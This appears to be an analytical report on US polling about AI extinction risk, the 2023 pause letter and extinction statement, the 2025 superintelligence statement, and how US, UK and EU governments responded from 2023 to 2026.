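Comparing the 2019 figure of 57% with Monmouth's 55% therefore doesn't show that worry had stopped growing. But the early polls do weaken one assumption behind the quiet approach, that the public would find the danger hard to take seriously. By 2015, more than two in five Americans were already telling phone pollsters that they were worried about it.

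General unease about AI rose sharply in 2023. Pew Research Center (2026) has regularly asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited, more concerned, or both equally. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. Pew recruits its panel instead of relying on volunteers and has given tablets to people without internet access, so this is probably the best evidence that attitudes changed that year. But people could have been concerned about jobs, cheating or privacy, so it isn't evidence that they were worried about extinction.

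### Did worry keep growing after 2023?

The safest way to look for a trend in public worry is to compare answers to the same question from the same pollster. Such comparisons show little sign of a steady rise up to the summer of 2026.

| Question | Results over time |
| --- | --- |
| YouGov: very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 37% (March 2025), 43% (June 2025) |
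| Reuters/Ipsos: AI could put humanity's future at risk | 61% (May 2023), 58% (August 2025) |
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 52% (August 2023), 51% (August 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |

The 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025) and from GovTech's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* Each of YouGov's 2025 surveys had about a thousand respondents and a margin of error of around 4 points, so the recovery between March and June may be partly noise. Ipsos may also have changed its wording slightly. In a Bentley-Gallup survey series, attitudes towards AI improved for two years before souring again in 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

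All of these results predate September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and others publicly called for slower development and new warnings emerged about AI agents getting out of control. Several pollsters then asked about extinction or loss of control, and their figures look much higher than those from 2023.

The closest match to an older question is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, which found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Monmouth's 2023 figures were 55% and 25%. This comparison is fairer than most because both pollsters offered two levels of worry and two levels of not being worried. But "concerned" is milder than "worried", and it is easier to agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that machines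 "could eventually pose" a threat. Quinnipiac's own May 2023 poll isn't comparable because it asked whether AI posed a danger to humanity (54%) or would benefit it (31%).

Public First polled 2,064 adults online for *Politico* on 13–15 September, and 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Without the "moderate" answers, the total is 37%. A few months earlier, 27% of registered voters in a poll for the magazine *The Argument* had said AI was likely to make humanity extinct. YouGov's comparable figure in April 2023 was 44%. Taken at face value, those last two figures would mean that fear had fallen by almost 40%.

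Fear of extinction probably did rise in the autumn of 2026, since Quinnipiac's figure is so far above Monmouth's. To measure the rise, pollsters would have to put the old and new wordings to random halves of the same sample. Broader attitudes hardly moved. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In October, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But 63% had already said in February that it was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and Pew had also let people say they weren't sure.

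Support for stopping AI development was also no higher than in 2023. In the *Politico* poll, 48% wanted a pause because AI was already "good enough", and 31% wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Pollsters in 2023 had asked people whether they supported or opposed a pause, without offering a slowdown as an option, so some of those who supported a pause may have only wanted development to slow.

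The partisan lean in concern about AI appears to have reversed after 2023. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 agreed that AI could threaten humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. In the *Politico* poll of September 2026, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump's. Trump had played down the danger by then, which may have influenced his supporters. The questions were different and most voters on both sides remained worried, so this is far from the partisan split that advocates of the quiet approach had feared. But it suggests that the issue was not firmly tied to either party in 2023, and that early leanings were easy to reverse.

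### How much did people think about it?

It is easy to tell a pollster that you are concerned about AI, so high figures for concern are only weak evidence that the issue is on people's minds. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's effects on themselves or on society. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. It had no comparable figures for other issues, and perhaps few people worry a lot every day about anything beyond their own lives. But the Reuters/Ipsos poll in May found that 82% were worried about a recession.

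Extinction was not the main concern of people who worried about AI. Rethink Priorities found that everyday worry was linked less closely to believing AI might cause extinction than to expecting it to do more harm than good. Its researchers suggested this was because harms such as losing a job are easier to picture.

The spring's warnings made little difference to how worried the public was. Between the two Rethink Priorities polls, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and spoke about the dangers of AI, and the Center for AI Safety released the extinction statement. In June, 68% still worried only a little or not at all. Elsey and Moss estimated that a randomly chosen American in June would be more worried than one from the earlier poll 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The June poll came only days after the statement, so it could not have captured any slower effect.

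Three years later, AI was still a top issue for only a few voters. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026 in which 27% thought extinction from AI was likely. Only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Among those who thought extinction was likely, fewer than one in ten did.

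Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at the magazine, thought this could change quickly once people saw effects in their own lives. Jain compared it with abortion, where polls had not shown how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court overturned it. In the same discussion, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care about AI.

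## How were the two open letters of 2023 designed?

The pause letter and the extinction statement came out two months apart. Some people signed both, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter made a specific demand, which gave people something to act on and a great deal to criticise. The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement asked for no particular policy, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed it.

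### What did the pause letter ask for?

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called for a public and verifiable pause of at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. During the pause, the companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also contained seven policy proposals, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI.

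Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first learned of it when the institute asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, whose foundation is a major donor to the institute. But Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said Musk had no role in drafting the letter, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

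The pause letter sought support from two groups that often disagreed. It asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and take over all jobs, and also whether to build nonhuman minds that might eventually replace humanity. Its first footnote cites both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by AI ethics researchers on the harms of large language models. The letter also quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before training future systems might become important "at some point", and replied that "that point is now".

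The threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", was memorable but vague. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful. The institute replied that the amount of computation used in training was a good proxy, so a pause could apply to training runs above some limit, but it didn't propose a number. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments* pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew how GPT-4 worked. Other companies therefore could not easily tell whether they had crossed the threshold.

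The six-month pause was also too short for the Future of Life Institute's own policy proposals. The institute admitted this, but hoped the pause would help build the political will for them. The letter did not specify what would go wrong if OpenAI trained its next model. One LessWrong user complained that it listed many bad things AI could do without claiming that GPT-5 would do any of them.

### Who had really signed?

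More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, as Fortune (2023) reported, and the total had reached 27,565 by 5 May. The signatories included the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and three researchers at DeepMind. Nobody from OpenAI signed, according to VICE's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*.

Pranksters added fake names to the early list of signatures. One was Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which made it look as if he wanted his own company to stop. Others were Bill Gates, the rapper Ja Rule, China's president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. The institute said that someone had shared the letter on social media before its official release, when the list wasn't ready. In *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, it told Gorrell that it had tightened its checks, but Altman's name then appeared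 again. Eventually it stopped displaying new signatures until its staff could catch up.

LessWrong users complained that the institute had published names on the pause letter before anyone had checked them. One of them had helped run an earlier petition in support of Scott Alexander, where the organisers read every name before adding it, which delayed names by only an hour or two. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that they trusted none of the names on the pause letter.

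Some real signatories also had doubts. Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI, wrote that he didn't think a six-month pause was the best idea. The psychologist Gary Marcus said that the letter wasn't perfect but that "the spirit is right".

### Why did AI ethics researchers object?

The attempt to recruit people who worried about present harms largely failed. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell, the four people credited on *Stochastic Parrots*, published a joint reply. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that they agreed with several of the recommendations, such as watermarking, and had proposed some of them in their own paper. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour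 practices, according to *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded.

The drafters had cited Bender's paper as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. Bender said that the paper was about harms such as the concentration of power in the hands of a few people and damage to the information ecosystem, and had never been about AI that was too powerful. Tegmark answered that citing someone only meant that they supported the sentence with the citation, not the whole letter. That doesn't meet Bender's complaint, because she objected to that very sentence.

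Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a more practical objection. He called the long-term concerns valid, but expected that exaggerated claims about AI's power would lead companies to lock down their models, making it harder for outsiders to study existing security problems. The institute replied that addressing future harms didn't compete with addressing present ones, and that it had supported the European Union's AI Act and other measures against present harms.

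### What did the AI safety community think?

Holly Elmore of PauseAI, a protest group that wants an indefinite global pause, says people in the field advised against the letter. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, she said the institute would never have published it if it had listened to "what everybody was telling them in the community". She thought that would have been a huge mistake, because the public was ready for the message. Elmore named nobody, and "everybody" is an exaggeration, since Bengio and Russell helped with the letter and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, signed it.

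But the LessWrong discussion shows that many people in the field did dislike the letter. One user argued that the letter would really stop only OpenAI, so its rivals would catch up during the pause and several companies would then be racing at about the same level. Another expected that companies unable to train bigger models would put more effort into research on better methods, which the user considered more dangerous. A third refused to sign because no known protocol could prove future systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and a signatory might later have to explain why they had claimed otherwise.

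Katja Grace signed the pause letter, and said in Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* that even a failed letter would help the next attempt if it attracted a lot of attention. She accepted that a six-month pause alone might be worse than no pause, because it could make the race between AI developers closer. But she thought both were bad outcomes, and that a short pause made a long one more likely. Her argument depends on this last claim, for which she had no direct evidence.

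### A halt enforced by treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and had warned about AI for about twenty years, thought the letter asked for far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in *TIME* on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month pause was better than nothing, but that he had not signed because the letter understated the danger (Yudkowsky, 2023). He expected that making superhuman AI safe could take at least thirty years.

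Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to shut down the large computer clusters, track every AI chip sold and cap the computing power that anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. International agreements would stop the work from moving abroad. If a country outside the agreements built a cluster, he wanted governments to be willing to destroy it by airstrike and to accept some risk of nuclear war.

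This explained how anyone would enforce a pause, which the institute had left open. Yudkowsky didn't need anyone else to sign his article, and few of the pause letter's signatories would have put their names to the sentence about airstrikes. That sentence dominated much of the debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the article's title, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. Some commenters said that he was only being frank about what any serious treaty involves. Others replied that he was proposing to attack countries that had never signed one. A commenter who put the chance of disaster below 20% called the plan "absolutely insane", but conceded that it made sense for someone as certain of doom as Yudkowsky.

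One forum user showed the article to four friends who didn't work on AI. The first found it hard to see why AI would want to kill everyone but thought a drastic slowdown made sense because experts took the danger seriously. The second also wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought.

### How did one sentence unite so many people?

The main clause of the extinction statement is "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and the remaining ten words compare that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) describes the short preamble, in which the Center for AI Safety said that people could find it difficult to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. The center wanted to make this easier and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. Something is common knowledge when everybody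 knows it and knows that everybody else does. A researcher who fears extinction but expects colleagues to laugh may keep quiet, even if half the colleagues are silent for the same reason.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, thought this was the situation in AI. He told Roose (*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023) that many people had expressed concern privately, and called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. The center first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and it then spread to the big AI companies. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff verified signatures by email or personal contact. This was easier with a few hundred well-known people than with tens of thousands of strangers.

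The more than 350 initial signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with professors from Chinese universities and experts on pandemics and nuclear technology. No leaders from Meta signed, and Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that Musk and Wozniak were also missing.

Brevity helped because anyone who signs a letter has to accept, or at least tolerate, every part of it. If a letter made seven proposals, 80% of the people invited to sign agreed with each, and opinions on them were independent, only about 21% (0.8⁷) would agree with all seven. Real opinions aren't independent, and people like Mostaque sign letters they partly disagree with, but each extra proposal still gives somebody a reason to refuse. Hendrycks said a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message.

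The signatories wanted different policies. Altman favoured government licences for the most advanced models and an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Bengio wanted to temporarily ban AI systems from pursuing goals in the real world. But both could agree that reducing the risk from AI should be a priority.

One objection is that the signatories had agreed on very little. As DW pointed out, the sentence left out how severe the risk was, how to reduce it and who should do so. Signing didn't commit Altman to any rule, and shortly before the statement he had threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe over proposed EU regulation, although he then partly backed down. The center could fairly reply that it had set out to show how many people were worried, which doesn't require a policy. But without one, nobody can cite the statement as support for any particular law.

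### Were the companies advertising?

Many critics suspected that the companies were using fear as advertising. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that fear of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) quotes the editorial and criticises it. Bender (2023) wanted regulators to rely on research into real harms, not on what the summary of *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* calls "glorified press releases about existential risks".

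Self-interest may partly explain why company heads signed the statement. Critics quoted in IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in 'risk of extinction'* argued that a licensing system could protect the largest developers from competitors. But self-interest doesn't explain why Hinton signed weeks after leaving Google, or why hundreds of academics with no product to sell did. Elmore suggested that people look for hidden motives because they can't believe anyone would build something they thought might kill everybody. She thinks the executives are sincere and accept more risk than most people would.

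The claim about investment is also hard to separate from the boom that ChatGPT started. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that the boom made people more worried about extinction, rather than the worry causing the boom.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly American and some British. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as an existential threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could cause,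 how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter.

In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't reduce people's rating of its capacity to cause immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and showed no clear change in the third. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

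One result did suggest that reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered dozens of hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, some will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment, with 4,800 people, showed no such drop. So the evidence is against a large effect, though slightly more mixed than the paper's title implies.

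These experiments can't show whether institutions get distracted. A person can worry about both biased software and extinction, but newspapers have limited space and regulators have limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the effects on political agendas, funding and regulation as open questions. According to IT Brew, an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found that press coverage gave disproportionate attention to existential risks. That fits the objection, but it doesn't prove that other risks would otherwise have received more coverage.

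Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who had signed the pause letter, argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price thought the acceptable risk for a technology that might kill everyone should be lower still. His argument is a good reason not to dismiss the risk of extinction, but it doesn't determine how a small regulator should divide its time. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, who signed the extinction statement, faced a similar choice because AI might draw attention away from climate change. He told Fortune that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it would deal with at least one of these problems in time.

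### What did each text achieve?

The pause letter did not achieve its main demand, as the leading companies did not pause, but it did make a pause a subject of public debate. A LessWrong user reported that the letter led an evening news bulletin on BBC Radio 4, and pollsters soon asked Americans about the idea of a pause. The institute said that UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, had used the letter to urge governments to move faster on AI ethics.

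Other claims are weaker. The institute pointed out that the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, had asked US regulators that same week to stop new GPT releases. But the group's president had signed the letter, and the group had probably started preparing its request before the letter came out.

The extinction statement put hundreds of experts on record. It is less clear whether it let company heads voice a concern they had kept private, since the pause letter's footnotes cite press interviews from early 2023 in which Hassabis urged caution about AI and Altman admitted to being a little scared of it. The chance to go public probably mattered more for less prominent people, who until then had no easy way to show that they shared the concern.

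The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the pause letter damaged the second text. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he wrote that he had declined to sign the letter but had been glad it existed, and that this was a mistake. For years afterwards, he said, opponents used it to mock anyone worried about advanced AI, as if they had all wanted that pause. Elmore believes the opposite, and nobody has measured either effect. The pause letter didn't stop Altman, Hassabis and Amodei from signing the second text two months later, and it may have made that text, a sentence with no demands, look moderate.

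### How did the 2025 statement combine the two designs?

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released another public statement, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute kept the pause letter's approach of calling for a halt to development, but took the single-sentence format and the aim of creating common knowledge from the extinction statement. It replaced the pause letter's GPT-4 threshold with one based on ability, defining superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

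| Text | What would stop? | Until when? | Who would enforce it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The companies, or governments if they failed to act |
| Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, March 2023 | All large training runs | Indefinitely | Governments, by treaty and if necessary by force |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nothing specified | Not applicable | Nobody specified |
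| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Nobody specified |

The statement had no date or list of policies, and it attracted a politically broader group of signers than either text from 2023. They included Hinton and Bengio, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Mowshowitz counted 32,214 signatures when he wrote about it, and the total later passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a separate petition.

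Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, called the statement counterproductive. He argued that any real policy based on it would be much less pleasant to sign, because a worldwide ban would need a global organisation with enormous power. Tegmark replied that people had rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice.

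Ball worried more about the safety condition. He didn't see how researchers could show that superintelligence was safe if the ban stopped the work they would need to do, and he said he would have kept quiet about a statement that simply opposed ever building it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who assumed that the drafters had added the condition as a compromise to win over people like Ball. Even supporters differed on what the statement meant. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) republished the institute's press release, which announced a call for prohibition but quoted Russell as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

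## Why did governments act so fast in 2023?

Between May and December 2023, the American and British governments and the European Union did more about the dangers of advanced AI than in all the years before. ChatGPT and the attention it drew probably explain the timing. What each government did depended more on its advisers, who in London and Washington included the heads of the AI companies and people from the AI safety community. Most of the measures were voluntary or easy to reverse, and President Trump cancelled the biggest American one in January 2025.

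### What did governments do?

On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and President Biden dropped in. The White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs* (2023) lists risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but does not mention extinction. The company heads agreed that AI needed better safeguards but committed only to further talks.

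Twelve days later Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. He suggested that the government license and test AI models above some threshold of capability (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and wanted rules for particular uses of AI but none for the technology itself. According to the law firm Pillsbury, senators from both parties, including Lindsey Graham and Cory Booker, supported a federal AI agency. Congress did not create one.

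Britain changed direction within about two months. On 24 April the government announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce. Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023) describes its job as developing "safe and reliable" models to rival ChatGPT and give Britain its own "sovereign" capability. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement included "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed (UK Government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023). In June Sunak put the technology investor Ian Hogarth in charge of the taskforce. Safety research was by then a key focus, as Computer Weekly's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI Foundation Model Taskforce* reported, and Hogarth answered directly to Sunak and the technology secretary. He also agreed to sell personal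 holdings in companies that built foundation models, according to the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023). In September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, telling Parliament that the new name acknowledged its work on risks to public safety and global security.

In July, seven American companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, with no fines for breaking them. They promised to have outsiders test their models before release, protect the models from theft and develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

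Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October, went further by requiring companies to tell the government about any training run that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. No model then known had used that much computing. The order therefore set a numerical threshold, which the Future of Life Institute had never done for "more powerful than GPT-4". Most of the order dealt with other subjects, such as civil rights, privacy and jobs.

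Two days later Britain opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed in a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute during the summit. Sunak had already announced in a speech that the taskforce would become the world's first such institute. In that speech, Computer Weekly reported, he also argued against early legislation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

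The EU was the only one of the three to pass binding legislation. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. In December 2023, negotiators agreed to add such rules. The Act requires developers of the largest models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, to assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents.

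### Was public attention enough?

American senators said that public attention had made them act. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, opened the May hearing by saying that it could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". Richard Blumenthal, its Democratic chairman, also said that Congress had an obligation to do better on AI because it had failed to act in time on social media.

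Neither of them dwelt on extinction. In his opening statement, Blumenthal said the loss of huge numbers of jobs was perhaps "the biggest nightmare". Later in the hearing, he quoted an old remark by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

The responses in Italy and China suggest that attention to ChatGPT was enough to make governments act quickly, even without warnings about extinction. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month over privacy and children's access. China published draft rules for generative AI in April and final ones in July, largely to control what chatbots could say. The AI safety community had little to do with either decision, and each government started with problems its officials already cared about.

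Britain and the United States also put staff and money into work on catastrophic risks, which is harder to explain. Public attention doesn't explain this very well. Few people worried about AI day to day, and those who did mostly had other harms in mind. ChatGPT had also been out for four months when British ministers published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators, and for almost five when they announced a taskforce to build a competitor to it.

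### Did the letters or the companies change Sunak's mind?

If the open letters had changed British policy, it should have shifted soon after they appeared. It didn't shift soon after the pause letter, which suggests that the letter was not a direct cause. When the government announced the taskforce about a month after the letter's publication, ministers were still thinking mainly about building AI.

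The extinction statement came too late to start the change. On 19 May, The National's *Rishi Sunak says guardrails needed to keep AI safe* (2023) reported that Sunak's tone had hardened, though he was then talking about jobs and disinformation. The meeting that covered existential threats took place on 24 May, and the Center for AI Safety released its statement on 30 May. Sunak shared the statement online and said the government was looking at the matter "very carefully". According to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he also told broadcasters that he had met the company heads the week before because of safety.

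The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells, however, wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* (2023) that claims about extinction seemed to have jolted Sunak into action. He also doubted that the concern was sincere, since the government had consistently sidelined existing harms such as algorithmic discrimination.

The influence of the letters is hard to separate from that of the companies, because the same people were behind both. Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran the three companies at Sunak's meeting, all signed the extinction statement six days later. The center had circulated the text in advance, so they may well have known about it when they met Sunak. Government papers from between 24 April and 24 May could settle the question, because if they show that officials were already advising Sunak about existential risk before the meeting, the companies were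 not the source.

Sunak later quoted the statement in October, in UK Government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), where he called a total loss of control over AI one of "the most unlikely but extreme cases". A prime minister who raises such a risk on his own authority risks sounding foolish, and the hundreds of experts who signed the statement had made it safer for him to do so.

If company heads were driving events, governments should have done what the companies wanted. The American measures of July 2023 fit this, since the companies had agreed to all of them. But Altman had also asked for licensing and did not get it, though he may not have wanted it much. The EU fits worst, because it added binding rules for his company's models even after he had threatened to leave Europe over the AI Act. The companies' requests may therefore explain much of the British response and some of the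 American one, but very little of the EU's.

### What did years of quiet work contribute?

Quiet work should have left evidence in measures that came before ChatGPT and in 2023 measures that drew on ideas or people governments would have struggled to find elsewhere. Jason Matheny's career provides some evidence of both kinds.

Matheny had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute before he joined the US government. He co-chaired the task force for the 2016 research plan, which included a passage on long-term AI safety and value alignment, including the possibility that AI systems might repeatedly improve themselves. These concerns were therefore in an official US document six years before ChatGPT. But the plan set priorities for research funding and placed no duties on companies, and no safety rules for AI developers followed.

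He next founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) with money from Open Philanthropy, worked in Biden's White House, and in July 2022 became head of RAND, a large research organisation that advises the government. That October, several weeks before ChatGPT came out, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. CSET researchers had done much of the early analysis of how such controls could work. This is good evidence that insiders could get results without public attention. But the government's stated reason was concern about China's military, and the controls did nothing to make American companies' models safer. Before ChatGPT, insiders seem to have succeeded where their proposals matched what national security officials already wanted.

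After ChatGPT, AI governance specialists could get more from governments. RAND has acknowledged that Matheny and some of his colleagues gave technical advice on Executive Order 14110. The order's reporting rule for large training runs also looks like the work of people who had thought about AI governance for years, because few others would have chosen to measure computing power. But the pause letter had publicly asked for the tracking of large pools of computing power seven months earlier, so the rule isn't proof of their influence.

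Britain also needed experts who could test models for extreme risks. In the summer of 2023 there were very few to recruit, and the AI safety community had trained a good share of them. The taskforce's advisers included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

Matheny had access to senior officials for about six years before ChatGPT but won few restraints on AI developers. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, his organisation was advising on a presidential order that did restrain them. His career suggests, though one case can't prove, that people inside government achieve much more when the public is paying attention, and that public attention has more effect when such people are already there.

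### Why do both sides claim 2023 as a success?

Supporters of the inside game point to influential people who shared their concerns. When critics complained in mid-2023 that the AI safety community had been unprepared, its defenders replied that RAND's president belonged to the community, that Britain's prime minister was concerned, and that the British funding was the biggest win so far. A former FHI researcher also gave some credit to *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. According to the researcher, some people involved in the UN Security Council's July 2023 discussion of AI had sensible views because UN staff had read the book.

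Supporters of the outside game point out that the insiders had already been in place for years. They argue that the insiders' proposals made no progress until voters and journalists started asking about AI, a view Hawley more or less shared.

Some of the most important contributions are hard to classify as either quiet or public. In April 2023 Hogarth, a well-connected investor who knew the companies from the inside, published a long essay in the *Financial Times* warning against a race to "God-like AI". Two months later he was running the taskforce. Ord's book was on sale to anybody, but if the FHI researcher was right, it mattered because a few officials read it.

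The two sides largely agree about 2023, when public attention and prepared insiders were both present. They disagree about whether the community could have gotten that attention earlier, and the events of 2023 alone aren't enough to settle this.

### What lasted?

| 2023 measure | What had become of it by December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| US voluntary commitments | Congress never made them law, and company leaders signed a similar voluntary accord in September 2026 |
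| Executive Order 14110 | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and still advises the prime minister |
| US AI Safety Institute | It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and seems to have changed its name again in 2026 |
| Summits on AI safety | The Paris summit of February 2025 turned to investment and opportunity |
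| EU rules for general-purpose models | They have applied since August 2025 |

Biden could act quickly because an executive order doesn't need Congress, but that also let Trump cancel his order within hours of taking office. Three weeks later, at the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. Within days, Britain renamed its institute and said it would focus on serious threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or free speech.

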